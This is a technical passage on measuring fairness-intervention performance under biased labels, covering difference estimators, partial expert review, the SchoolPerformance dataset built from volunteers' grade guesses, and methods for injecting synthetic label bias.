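Suppose A scores 82% and B 80% on 1,000 cases, with $n_A=40$ and $n_B=20$. The paired standard error is 0.77 points, so the 2-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different people would raise the standard error to 1.75 points, and the difference would no longer be clear. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such pairs, divides $n_A-n_B$ by $\sqrt{n_A+n_B}$, which gives 2.58 here and a p-value of about 0.01.

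With yes-or-no labels, the 60 cases on which exactly one model is right are the cases on which the two predictions differ, whichever label is used. Switching from $Y$ to $Z$ can't change the total of 60, only how it divides between the models. On the recorded labels, the same 60 cases might split 25 to 35 in favour of B. A researcher who only wants to know which of the two models is better therefore needs reference labels for those 60 people, not all 1,000.

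### When only some cases have a reference label

Reference labels are often expensive. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, cite labelling times of 2 to 15 minutes per medical image. An organisation with 5,000 test cases might pay experts to review 300 of them. Scoring the model on only those 300 would ignore useful information in the other 4,700 recorded labels, even though those labels are biased.

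Let $s^Y_i$ be 1 if the model's prediction for case $i$ equals the recorded label and 0 otherwise, and let $s^Z_i$ be the same for the reference label. With $N$ cases in total and a random subsample of $n$ that has both labels, the estimate of unbiased accuracy is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} s^Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{subsample}} (s^Z_i - s^Y_i).$$

The first average is recorded accuracy, which is precise but biased. The second estimates the correction for that bias, so adding it to the first removes the bias on average. This works no matter how biased the recorded labels are.

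Suppose recorded accuracy on all 5,000 cases is 84%, and the two labels differ in 30 of the 300 reviewed cases. The model's prediction matches the recorded label in 21 of those 30 cases and the second label in the other 9. The mean difference is $(9-21)/300$, or −4 percentage points, so the estimate of unbiased accuracy is 80%.

Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalized it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using a machine-learning system's predictions as the cheap measurement. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to testing models, using an AI system's labels in place of most human ones. In the loan example, the bank's old decisions take the place of the AI's labels.

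### How disagreement between the labels determines the precision

Write $D_i = s^Z_i - s^Y_i$. If all $N$ cases had reference labels, the researcher would just average $s^Z$ over them. The estimate above equals that ideal average plus an error, which is the mean of $D$ in the subsample minus the mean of $D$ over all cases. Because the subsample is random, the error is zero on average and uncorrelated with the ideal average, so the two variances add:

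$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma_D^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the true unbiased accuracy and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of $D$. When the labels agree, $D$ is 0. When they differ, it is 1 if the model corrects the error and −1 if it repeats it. The average of $D^2$ is therefore $d$, and the average of $D$ is the gap between the two accuracies, $2c-d$, with $c$ the share of cases in which the model corrects an error. This gives

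$$\sigma_D^2 = d-(2c-d)^2.$$

The squared term is usually tiny, so the precision depends almost entirely on how often the labels disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for language models that grade other models' answers. The paper assumes that the large set and the double-labelled set are separate samples, which makes the variance slightly larger.

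In the example, $\sigma_D^2 = 0.10-0.04^2 = 0.0984$. The variance is $0.16/5000 + (1/300-1/5000)\times 0.0984 = 0.00034$, and the standard error is 1.84 points. Using the 300 reviewed cases alone gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16/300}$, or 2.31 points. Adding the recorded labels therefore narrows the 95% interval from ±4.5 points to ±3.6. To get the same precision without them, the organisation would have to review about 470 cases.

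The next table repeats the calculation for other disagreement rates. The model still has 80% unbiased accuracy and corrects 30% of the label errors.

| Labels disagree in | Standard error | Equivalent number of reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.97 points | 1,690 |
| 5% | 1.37 points | 850 |
| 10% | 1.84 points | 470 |
| 20% | 2.53 points | 250 |

In the last row, the correction is worse than ignoring the recorded labels. The two approaches perform equally well when $\sigma_D^2 = \theta(1-\theta)$, which is roughly 16% disagreement for a model with 80% accuracy and about 9% for one with 90%. The correction therefore helps less as the model gets more accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds the same pattern with a different correction method, whose advantage over using human labels alone is greatest near 50% accuracy.

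A weight on the recorded labels prevents most of this loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{subsample}} s^Z_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} s^Y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{subsample}} s^Y_i\right).$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original correction, and setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the recorded labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the recorded labels are biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). The best $\lambda$ here is the covariance of $s^Y$ and $s^Z$ divided by the variance of $s^Y$. In the example it is 0.73, which lowers the standard error to 1.76 points.

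Researchers normally have to estimate the weight from the same few cases. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the weighted estimate can then be worse than one from the trusted labels alone if the two measurements are only weakly correlated. To avoid this with normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. This threshold is about 0.06 for 300 cases, which is easy to meet, but 0.24 for a group of 20.

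*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the source of cheap labels is no more accurate than the model under test, corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of trusted labels required. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. This limit matters for fairness interventions in particular because a successful intervention may produce a model that is more accurate than the recorded labels, so those labels can't be expected to replace many expert reviews.

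An organisation can also use the variance formula to work out how many cases to review, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this. With the simple correction, the organisation in the example would need about 1,120 reviewed cases for a standard error of 1 point, compared with 1,600 if it used reviewed cases alone.

### Error rates by group from a partial sample

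A group's true positive rate is the share of the group that is both deserving and accepted, divided by the share that is deserving. Both shares depend on $Z$, so a researcher has to estimate each with the help of the subsample and then divide.

Gao and Gronsbell's more flexible method uses the labelled cases in each group to fit a regression that predicts the true label from the model's score and any other available information. It then fills in the missing labels with these predictions and averages over the unlabelled cases. Even if the regression is wrong about individuals, the group rates converge to the right values as the samples grow, as long as the regression includes the model's score and the model's yes-or-no decision. In two medical audits, the method cut the variance by about half compared with using the labelled cases alone. In a dual-label dataset, the recorded label could be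 one of the inputs to the regression.

The main obstacle is having too few informative cases. Of 300 reviewed cases, only the 30 with conflicting labels provide information about the bias, and a small group may contain three or four of them. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because the correction methods became unstable with fewer. It estimated regression coefficients, which is harder than estimating accuracy, but many audits will still have fewer than 200 expert labels per group.

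### Choosing which cases to review

The organisation doesn't have to review a uniform random sample. *Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation* (2025) describes two-phase sampling for medical records, in which researchers first collect inexpensive information on everyone and then use it to decide whom to check more carefully. Here that information includes the recorded label, the group and the model's prediction.

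Each case gets a known probability $\pi_i$ of review, and the correction becomes $\frac{1}{N}\sum D_i/\pi_i$, summed over the reviewed cases. Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes up for the oversampling, so a case with a 2% chance of review is weighted to represent 50 similar cases.

Suppose all the label errors in the example are wrongful refusals in group B, which has 1,250 refused applicants. If the organisation reviews 240 of them and 60 of the other 3,750 cases, the standard error falls from 1.84 to 1.05 points with the same total of 300 reviews. The 60 reviews are still necessary because the organisation can't assume the other labels are correct. Even if it finds no errors among the 60, up to about 5% of the 3,750 could be wrong.

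*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends this approach for correcting labels a language model assigned to job postings. In its example, 13% of postings belong to the category of interest and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate depends on those 18.

### If the subsample is not random

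The correction assumes that the average difference between the two scores is the same in the reviewed cases as in all the cases. If it isn't, the estimate is off by the discrepancy, and increasing $N$ or $n$ doesn't remove that error.

A bank might learn the true outcome only for approved applicants. If all its label errors are wrongful refusals, as before, the two labels always agree among approved applicants, so the correction is zero and the bank estimates unbiased accuracy at 84%, when the true figure is 80%. Because the bank has seen no disagreement, the standard error formula gives only about half a point, and the 95% interval runs from 83% to 85%. The correction can also be too large if the reviewed cases come from applicants who appealed, because those cases probably contain more wrongful refusals than usual.

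Weighting can correct for an uneven sample, but only under the conditions that *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) sets out: the researcher controls the probability of review, knows it for each case, and gives every case some chance of being reviewed. The bank's refused applicants have no chance of being reviewed, so weighting cannot make up for their absence. For appeals, a researcher could estimate the probabilities from the applicants' features, but that works only if nothing outside the data affects both who appeals and whose refusal was wrong.

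When no case has both labels, for instance because experts have reviewed one set of people and ordinary decision-makers another, the mean difference is impossible to compute. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky propose an alternative in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*. They train a separate model to imitate each decision-maker, run all the models on the experts' cases, and compare each model's true positive rates across groups. This ranks the decision-makers by bias but doesn't estimate how biased each one is. The proof that the ranking is correct assumes that the researcher has specified the right form of model for how each person decides.

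## A student dataset with exam results and human guesses

To build their student dataset, Lenders and Calders took exam results that two schools already had and then collected biased guesses from volunteers. The guesses are the recorded label $Y$, and the exam results are the reference label $Z$. Lenders and Calders published the study as *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), and Lenders's thesis describes it in more detail. Defrance and colleagues call the dataset SchoolPerformance.

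### The Portuguese school records

The students attended two secondary schools in Portugal in 2005 and 2006. In *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance*, Cortez and Silva wanted to predict results in mathematics and Portuguese, two core subjects with serious failure rates in Portugal at the time. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the data, *Student Performance* (2014), lists 30 features from school reports and questionnaires, including parents' jobs, weekly study time, absences and alcohol consumption. Students reported much of this themselves, and Lenders doubts that all of them told the truth about their drinking or studying. Grades run from 0 to 20, and 10 is a pass.

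Lenders and Calders first dropped every record with a final grade of 0, which left 430 records of boys and 560 of girls. They then drew 428 of each at random to make up the 856 cases, so that every volunteer could judge four boys and four girls. Since a grade of 0 is a fail, dropping those records made the pass rate in the dataset somewhat higher than it was in the schools.

A student can appear twice, once for mathematics and once for Portuguese. The thesis's datasheet (a standard questionnaire on how a dataset was created) confirms this but doesn't give the number of such students. It could be large, since 382 students in the original files took both courses. The 856 cases therefore contain less information than 856 different students would. A random split can also put a student's mathematics record in the training set and their nearly identical Portuguese record in the test set. Researchers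 can avoid this by matching records on their features and keeping each student's records in the same set.

### Reasons for treating the exam results as fair

Lenders gives three reasons for treating the exam results as fair with respect to sex. Every student took the exam and had a chance to show what they could do, unlike a refused loan applicant. Teachers usually grade with a predefined rubric, which makes the result fairly objective. The pass rates are also close, at 84.3% for girls and 80.8% for boys.

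The first reason is the strongest, because it means no student's outcome is missing because of somebody else's decision. The second is weaker than it looks. Lenders describes the grade as the result of the course's third exam, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository calls it the final year grade, issued at the third period. If teachers considered classwork or behaviour, their opinion of a student could have affected the grade in ways that a written exam's rubric would prevent.

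The similar pass rates are only modest evidence that the grades are fair. They would show fairness if boys and girls were equally good at the subjects, but assuming so is a form of the "we're all equal" assumption, which Lenders criticizes elsewhere in the same chapter. Boys in these data study less than girls, for example, so a gap of 3.5 points could be too large, too small or about right.

Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, tested the original grades from the Portuguese course in another way. They trained a classifier on the grades without any fairness constraint and found that its positive prediction rates and true positive rates were almost equal for boys and girls. They concluded that the data show very little or no bias by sex on the most common measures, though the gap in equalized odds was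 larger. Comparing true positive rates can't rule out biased grading, because it treats those same grades as correct.

Students don't all have the same chance to prepare, even for a perfectly fair exam. The original data record whether a student had extra paid classes or educational support from the family. The reference label shows only whether a student passed, so "fail" is correct even for a student who would have passed with the same help as others. Lenders therefore warns against using the dataset to test whether an intervention makes up for unequal preparation.

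### A pilot with the sex on the profiles swapped

Lenders and Calders expected people to underestimate boys, because of common stereotypes that boys are lazier and less mature at school. They tested this in a pilot before collecting guesses for the whole dataset. (The thesis's text gives 157 participants after quality checks, but its tables and statistical tests add up to 169.)

All participants saw the same eight student profiles, four from girls and four from boys. The real grades in each group of four were 8, 10, 13 and 15. About half of the participants saw the profiles with the correct sex. The other half saw them with the sex and names swapped, but everything else the same. If people gave the male version of a profile a lower grade, the reason had to be the stated sex.

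Participants rated the male version significantly lower on three of the eight profiles, with p-values of 0.023, 0.046 and 0.046. None of these passes the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.006 for eight tests. But three significant results out of eight, all against boys, are more than chance would usually produce. The pilot is therefore reasonable evidence of a bias against some boys, but it provides little evidence of how large that bias is.

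The pilot also tested stereotype activation, which means showing people stereotypical information before they make a judgment. Some participants first saw statistics in which boys did worse at school. For one profile, a student who studied for less than two hours a week and drank heavily, these participants guessed about 3 points higher for the female version than for the male one. Participants in the other conditions guessed slightly lower for the female version. This interaction had a p-value of 0.001, so it remains significant after the correction. For the two profiles that looked most like good students, with long study hours, neither the student's sex nor the statistics had a clear effect.

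### The main experiment

Between January and March 2022, 107 participants each judged eight different students, so each of the 856 cases has one guess. Each profile listed eight features: the reason for choosing the school, the parents' education, study time, absences, free time, going out, alcohol consumption, and whether the student was in a relationship. A first name common in English-speaking countries indicated the student's sex. Participants saw all eight profiles on one page in random order, dragged the names into a ranking by expected performance, and typed a grade from 0 to 20 next to each name.

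Before this task, each participant was in one of three conditions:

- no extra information;
- three example students with their grades, two boys with 5 and 10 and a girl with 17;
- a chart of risk factors that hurt boys more than girls, such as more than six absences, which made boys about 15% more likely to fail but girls only about 4%.

Lenders and Calders kept the three conditions to add a further layer of bias, and because real decision-makers also work from different assumptions.

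Muhammad (2022), who analysed the released file for a university course, reports average grades from which one can compare the conditions:

| | Girls | Boys | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, no extra information | 14.1 | 12.7 | 1.4 |
| Guess after three examples | 13.4 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Guess after statistics | 14.5 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Actual grade | 12.1 | 11.8 | 0.4 |

Participants overestimated both sexes, but girls by much more. Most of the gap was present even when participants had no extra information. The statistics seem to have widened it by almost a point, but this effect is not significant in Muhammad's regression (p = 0.18). The regression also treats each participant's eight guesses as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

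The participants came from social media and two websites where people fill in each other's surveys. Some took part without a reward, and others received responses to their own surveys in return. About 69% were women and 63% were between 18 and 24 years old. None was a teacher deciding about a student in their own class, and wrong guesses had no consequences for the student or the participant. Careless answers probably added random error. The effect of the lack of consequences on bias is less clear, since people with real responsibility might suppress a stereotype, or might rely on it more when they are busy. Each student received only one guess, so researchers can't check whether a second person would have agreed.

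The dataset treats sex as binary because the Portuguese schools' data did. Lenders points out that people who don't identify as male or female may face quite different discrimination, which nobody can study with these records.

### Two ways to turn guesses into labels

A classifier needs yes-or-no labels, so Lenders and Calders had to convert the guesses. The pass-fail rule labels a student "pass" if the guessed grade is at least 10. The ranking rule changes the labels of each participant's two highest-ranked students to "pass" and those of the two lowest-ranked to "fail". The next table compares both versions of the label with the exam results.

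| Rule and group | Guessed pass, passed | Guessed pass, failed | Guessed fail, passed | Guessed fail, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail, girls | 319 | 56 | 42 | 11 |
| Pass-fail, boys | 267 | 44 | 79 | 38 |
| Ranking, girls | 307 | 17 | 54 | 50 |
| Ranking, boys | 241 | 7 | 105 | 75 |

Under the ranking rule, the labels disagree in $17+54+7+105 = 183$ cases, or 21.4%. A model that reproduces the guesses perfectly is therefore 78.6% accurate on the exam results. Predicting a pass for everyone is more accurate, at 82.6%, because 707 of the 856 students passed. Under the pass-fail rule, the labels disagree in 25.8% of cases, so a model that reproduces the guesses perfectly is 74.2% accurate.

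In the label-bias notation used earlier, the ranking rule turns a deserved yes into a no for 30.3% of the boys and 15.0% of the girls who passed. It turns a deserved no into a yes for 8.5% of the boys and 25.4% of the girls who failed. Both differences disadvantage boys, but the second pair of rates is uncertain because only 82 boys and 67 girls failed. The guessed pass rates are 57.9% for boys and 75.7% for girls, a gap about five times as large as the one in the exam results.

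Lenders used the ranking rule for the benchmark because the pass-fail rule gives 100 failing students a pass, while most fairness interventions aim to correct undeserved refusals. This choice is understandable for a first test, but it adapts the data to the methods, which is also why Lenders criticizes simulated data.

### Which label do the middle four students keep?

The ranking rule covers the top two and the bottom two of every eight students. The thesis doesn't state which label the other four keep, but the counts strongly suggest it is the exam result.

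With 107 participants, the rule directly sets 214 labels to "fail". The table contains 284 "fail" labels, so the other 70 must belong to students ranked in the middle. Suppose first that these 70 students were labeled "fail" because their guessed grades were below 10. Comparing the two rules then implies that roughly two thirds of the bottom-ranked students with a guessed grade of 10 or more actually failed. Only 29% of all students with a guessed grade below 10 failed. It would be very strange if participants were so much better at spotting failures among the students they expected to pass.

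If the middle students keep their exam results, the failure rates are what one would expect from people who can predict exam results a little. Of the students ranked in the top two, 11% failed, compared with 16% in the middle and 26% in the bottom two.

On this reading, half of the recorded labels are not guesses. The labels for the 428 middle cases are correct by construction, so all 183 disagreements fall among the other 428, where the two labels differ 43% of the time. A model trained on the ranking labels then learns partly from the reference labels, which a bank or an employer would not have. The 78.6% agreement rate also overstates how accurate the participants' judgments were.

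Researchers who want labels made only from guesses can use the pass-fail rule. They could also fail the bottom two of every eight and pass the other six. If the reading above is right, those labels would match the exam results in 70.4% of cases. The released file includes every guessed grade and rank, along with the participant's number and condition.

### How much of the gap comes from the student's sex

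The male and female versions of a profile in the pilot were otherwise identical, but the boys and girls in the main experiment were different people with different habits. A participant who ignored the names but thought that students who studied little would fail would still have ranked boys lower on average.

Lenders searched the ranking labels for subgroups with many undeserved fails, and short study time came out on top. From the counts for that subgroup one can work out how many students of each sex passed the exam but have a "fail" label:

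| Weekly study time | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 66 of 184 (36%) | 28 of 88 (32%) |
| 2 hours or more | 39 of 244 (16%) | 26 of 340 (8%) |
| All | 105 of 428 (25%) | 54 of 428 (13%) |

Among students who studied very little, boys and girls received undeserved fails at similar rates, but more than twice as many boys as girls studied this little. If boys had the girls' error rate at each level of study time, about 77 of them would have an undeserved fail instead of 105. The difference in study time accounts for a little under half of the gap between the sexes. The rest may come from the names or from other features. Among students with very high alcohol consumption, the rate of undeserved fails was slightly higher for girls (37%) than for boys (34%), and most of these students were boys.

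This affects which interventions can work but not the scoring, because an undeserved fail is an error whatever caused it. A method that looks for boys who fared worse than similar girls won't find much to correct among students who study little, because both sexes fared badly in that group. Lenders counts such patterns as an advantage over simulated data. They make the dataset more realistic, but they also make it harder to say which part of the error a fairness intervention should remove.

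### Four interventions on the student data

Lenders and Calders trained four fairness interventions on the ranking labels and scored them on both labels. Two of the interventions change the training labels before an ordinary classifier learns from them:

- Massaging relabels borderline cases. It changes some boys from "fail" to "pass" and the same number of girls from "pass" to "fail", until both groups have the same pass rate.
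- Situation testing compares each person with the most similar people in both groups. If a boy has a "fail" and similar girls passed much more often than similar boys, the method treats his label as discriminatory and corrects it.

The other two act during training:

- Meta-fair learning builds its own classifier, which maximizes accuracy while keeping a chosen fairness measure above a set level.
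- Exponentiated gradient reduction trains an ordinary classifier again and again. Each time it changes how much an error on each case counts, until the predictions meet the fairness goal.

The goal for these last two was demographic parity. Lenders and Calders combined every method except meta-fair learning with three classifiers: a small neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) and logistic regression. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, and mostly kept a software library's default settings. They also included the upper and lower baselines.

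Massaging and exponentiated gradient reduction narrowed the gap in pass rates between boys and girls, but they were less accurate on the exam results than no intervention. Lenders calls this window dressing, because the two groups have similar pass rates while many of the wrong students pass. Situation testing did better, especially with logistic regression, although its success depended a lot on the classifier. Meta-fair learning had acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap. The upper baseline was the most accurate and had the smallest gap.

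The methods ranked quite differently when measured against the human guesses. A researcher with only those labels would have judged massaging and exponentiated gradient reduction effective, because they reduced the gap without losing much accuracy as measured against the guesses.

Lenders leaves the reasons for these results to later work, but the counts suggest a reason for massaging's result. To equalize the guessed pass rates in the full dataset, massaging has to change 38 boys to "pass" and 38 girls to "fail". Of the boys' 180 "fail" labels, 105 are wrong, so most changes to boys' labels would be right even if massaging picked boys at random. But only 17 of the girls' 324 "pass" labels are wrong, so nearly every change to a girl's label adds an error. With random picks, about 24 of the 76 changes would be right, and the share of correct training labels would fall from 78.6% to 75.4%.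 If massaging instead changed 76 boys to "pass" and no girls to "fail", the share would rise to about 80.1%.

Massaging uses a classifier's scores to find borderline cases instead of picking at random, which should help, though the classifier has learned from the biased labels. Even so, so few girls have undeserved passes that almost any method that lowers the girls' pass rate will hurt students who passed the exam. Situation testing in its usual form only corrects "fail" labels in the disadvantaged group, which may be why it did better here. Massaging might do better in a dataset where the favoured group had received many undeserved passes.

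The baselines did not include the constant prediction, whose 82.6% accuracy would have been hard to beat, since the accuracy axis of the thesis's chart has marks only from 70% to 80%. Balanced accuracy would also have been useful, because a method can gain accuracy here just by predicting that more students pass.

With 856 cases, small differences between methods are also uncertain. If two models disagree on a tenth of the students, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a gap of less than two points could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because some students appear twice. Lenders recommends the dataset as one test case among several and warns that an intervention that works well on it may fail on another decision task.

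## Adding known bias to trusted labels

A researcher can get two labels for each case without asking volunteers to guess, by taking labels they trust, or at least agree to trust, and applying a formula that makes some of them wrong. The originals serve as the reference label $Z$ and the altered copy as the recorded label $Y$. Because the researcher chose the formula, they know which labels are wrong and why, and can make the bias as strong or weak as they like.

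The trusted labels can come from a simulation or from real data. In a simulation, a program generates the people, their features, their groups and both labels. With real data, the researcher keeps the people and their features and alters only a copy of the labels. This preserves real correlations, such as the one between age and income, but also any errors already in the labels.

In 2016, Fish and colleagues avoided the problem of old errors by inventing a protected group. They added a random feature with two values to each of three real datasets and treated the people with one of the values as members of the group. They then changed each positive label in the group to negative with a probability of 20%. Nobody can have discriminated against an invented group, so old errors should be about equally common inside and outside it. The drawback is that no other feature reveals who belongs to the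 group, whereas a real applicant's address or job often reveals their race or sex.

Fish and colleagues' score, resilience to random bias, is the share of people in the protected group with a positive original label whom the classifier marks positive. They wanted this score because crude methods did suspiciously well on accuracy and demographic parity. One such method approves random people from the protected group until the groups' approval rates match. On US census data, with an algorithm that combines many simple rules, it had a resilience of 47%. Their own method, which approves the refused people about whom the classifier was least sure, reached 55%. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 people, both scored 86%. The score is only useful alongside a measure of error, because it ignores false positives and gives 100% to a classifier that approves everyone.

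### Opposite results on the two labels

Wick and colleagues used both constructions. Their simulation follows the formula

$$P(x,a,z,y) = P(x,a,z)\;P_\beta(y \mid x,a,z),$$

where $x$ stands for the features, $a$ for the group, $z$ for the unbiased label and $y$ for the biased one. The factor $P(x,a,z)$ describes a world without label bias, and $P_\beta$ adds bias of strength $\beta$. In the simulated world, both the features and the unbiased label are independent of the group.

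For their other dataset, they used the COMPAS records of criminal defendants instead of a simulated world and declared "by fiat" that the labels for reoffending within two years were unbiased. They did not believe this, noting that the records come from one county in Florida and that the labels rest on the assumption that no crime goes uncaught. This matters little when studying how a known error affects scores, but a classifier that does well on these labels isn't necessarily fair to real defendants.

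The groups in the COMPAS data have different reoffending rates, so Wick and colleagues also made a version in which they dropped cases until the rates were equal. They trained ordinary and fairness-constrained classifiers on the corrupted labels and scored them on both versions. (Their accuracy measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true positives that it finds. They computed it for each class and took a weighted average.)

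With equal rates and a bias strength of 0.25, the fairer classifiers scored lower on the corrupted labels and higher on the original ones, although the predictions were the same in both comparisons. Wick and colleagues found that the fair classifiers' advantage on the original labels grew with the amount of label bias, both in the simulation and on the COMPAS data.

On the COMPAS data with unequal rates, making the classifiers fairer lowered their score even on the original labels when the injected bias was weak, and raised it only when the bias was strong enough. A small example shows why. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B deserve a positive label, but a share $d_B$ of group B's deserved positives are recorded as negatives. Suppose also that two models both rank the deserving people first. One accepts group B at its recorded rate, so it wrongly rejects a share $0.4\,d_B$ of the group.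 The other accepts group B at group A's rate of 50%, so it wrongly accepts 10% of group B. The second model is less accurate than the first when $d_B$ is below 25% and more accurate when it is above that.

Wick and colleagues then held label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making positive cases rarer in the protected group, but only in the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Two fairness methods that relied on the training data overcompensated, which made them unfair to the other group and lowered their F1 scores on both labels.

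Their own method stayed almost perfectly balanced. It penalizes the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, which it computes on people without labels. A bank could do the same with all its applicants, including those it refused. But the method worked here because the unlabelled people had no selection bias. A bank whose applicants are an unusual sample would not have that advantage.

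### Formulas for making labels wrong

The simplest formulas change labels at random within a group. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) used two of them in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*. One gives each member of a favoured group a positive label with probability $\tau$, whatever the original label was. The other also gives everyone else a negative label with probability $\tau$. Fish and colleagues' formula produces only undeserved refusals, but both of these produce undeserved approvals, so a method that only corrects refusals will correct at most some of the wrong labels.

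Oliveira e Silva and colleagues applied the formulas to ordinary datasets on subjects such as advertising and phishing, using a yes-or-no feature in each as the group. They compared six methods that try to find and repair wrong labels before training. A hybrid of clustering and classification had the best balance of fairness and predictive performance, while a method based on clustering alone reduced discrimination most but gave worse predictions. They also scored models on test labels corrected by the same repair method, to imitate having no clean labels. They advise caution with those results because such a score partly measures the repair method's consistency with itself.

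*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) adds bias by moving a threshold instead of changing labels at random. Its dataset contains 129,993 Americans, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to sign up for a state agency's services. The trusted label is positive from a score of 0.5. The biased label is positive from 0.3 for white people and from 0.7 for black people. The errors therefore affect only people with middling scores, and a black person with a score of 0.9 keeps the positive label. Random changes would be equally likely to affect anyone whose trusted label is positive, whatever their score.

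They used this formula to test six fairness measures in two different worlds. In one, they kept only the white people and assigned race at random, which made the groups equal. All six measures then rated the clean data as the least biased. In the other world they kept the real groups, where 54% of white people but only 12% of black people had a positive trusted label. There, every measure found substantial bias in the clean data, and most barely reacted when Hinnefeld and Mammo added label bias. None of the measures could distinguish a real difference between groups from an injected one. (The scores came from an earlier model, which may have been biased itself, as Hinnefeld and Mammo acknowledge.)

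In *Bias on Demand*, Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for several kinds of bias. Historical bias means, for example, that past discrimination has actually lowered a group's salaries, while measurement bias means that the data understate them. The simulator can also leave out members of a group or omit a relevant feature. Adriaensen and colleagues used it to generate datasets of 10,000 cases. They point out that historical and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent, although the simulator has a separate setting for each.

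The distinction still matters when a researcher chooses the reference label. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes a loan simulator of the same type, in which past disadvantage can lower an applicant's underlying score before a threshold turns that score into the "ground-truth" label. Measurement errors then distort a copy. If discrimination has made an applicant too poor to repay, the ground-truth label is a refusal, and a model that refuses the applicant counts as correct. A researcher who thinks lenders should make up for past disadvantage would need a label from before the disadvantage lowered the score.

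### A fair world and its biased copies

Legast and colleagues tested injected bias more systematically than earlier work did. They build on Favier and colleagues' fair-world framework, in which the observed data are a distorted copy of a hypothetical world where the desired fairness conditions hold. A good model is one whose predictions are accurate in that fair world. Favier and colleagues point out that Wick and colleagues' experiments also fit this framework.

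Nobody can observe the fair world, so Legast and colleagues used real datasets in which men and women have similar results. They assumed that each sample is representative and that everyone in it has the label they deserve. One dataset covers the Portuguese course from the student records, with the real grades but without the volunteers' guesses. The others cover a science course and a social science course at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The positive label is a pass.

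| Dataset | Cases | Disadvantaged group | Pass rate | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | Boys (40.9%) | 84.6% | 5.7 points |
| Student, balanced | 532 | Boys (50%) | 81.2% | 0 |
| Open University, science | 7,040 | Men (81.7%) | 48.2% | 2.5 points |
| Open University, social science | 7,632 | Men (11.6%) | 48.7% | 2.6 points |

Legast and colleagues made the balanced version by removing 117 girls who had passed. This selection makes the "we're all equal" assumption hold exactly in the dataset. But if girls really were somewhat better at Portuguese, the balanced version represents the school less accurately than the original does.

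They inject label bias through the score behind the label, such as an exam grade, with a formula adapted from Baumann and colleagues:

$$S_b = S - \beta_l \cdot A \cdot \text{scale} + N, \qquad N \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \beta_n \cdot \text{scale}).$$

Here $S$ is the real score and $A$ is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The scale is half the range of the scores, $\beta_l$ sets the size of the penalty, and $N$ is random noise whose size depends on $\beta_n$. The biased label is positive if $S_b$ reaches the original threshold.

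For grades from 0 to 20, the scale is 10, so every boy loses 2 points when $\beta_l = 0.2$. The noise setting is $\beta_n = 0.1$, which appears to mean a standard deviation of 1 point. On that reading of the formula, a boy with an 11 has an 84% chance of a recorded fail, because the noise must add at least 1 point to bring him back to the pass mark of 10. A boy with a 15 has almost no chance of a recorded fail. A girl with an 11 has a 16% chance, because the noise affects girls too. At $\beta_l = 0.9$, boys lose 9 points and hardly any of them pass, so results at the top of the range describe discrimination far more extreme than most real cases.

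In the label bias that Favier and colleagues analyse mathematically, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the group and the deserved label. Here it also depends on how far the student is from the threshold.

Legast and colleagues also removed people from the training data in three ways:

- Random selection removes members of the disadvantaged group at random, as when data on a minority are harder to collect.
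- Self-selection mostly removes members of that group with low scores. For example, women with weaker qualifications may be less likely than similar men to apply for jobs in male-dominated fields.
- Malicious selection removes people with positive labels from the disadvantaged group and people with negative labels from the other group, as someone might do to make the groups look different.

Because the researchers had removed these people themselves, they could still score each model on the complete test set.

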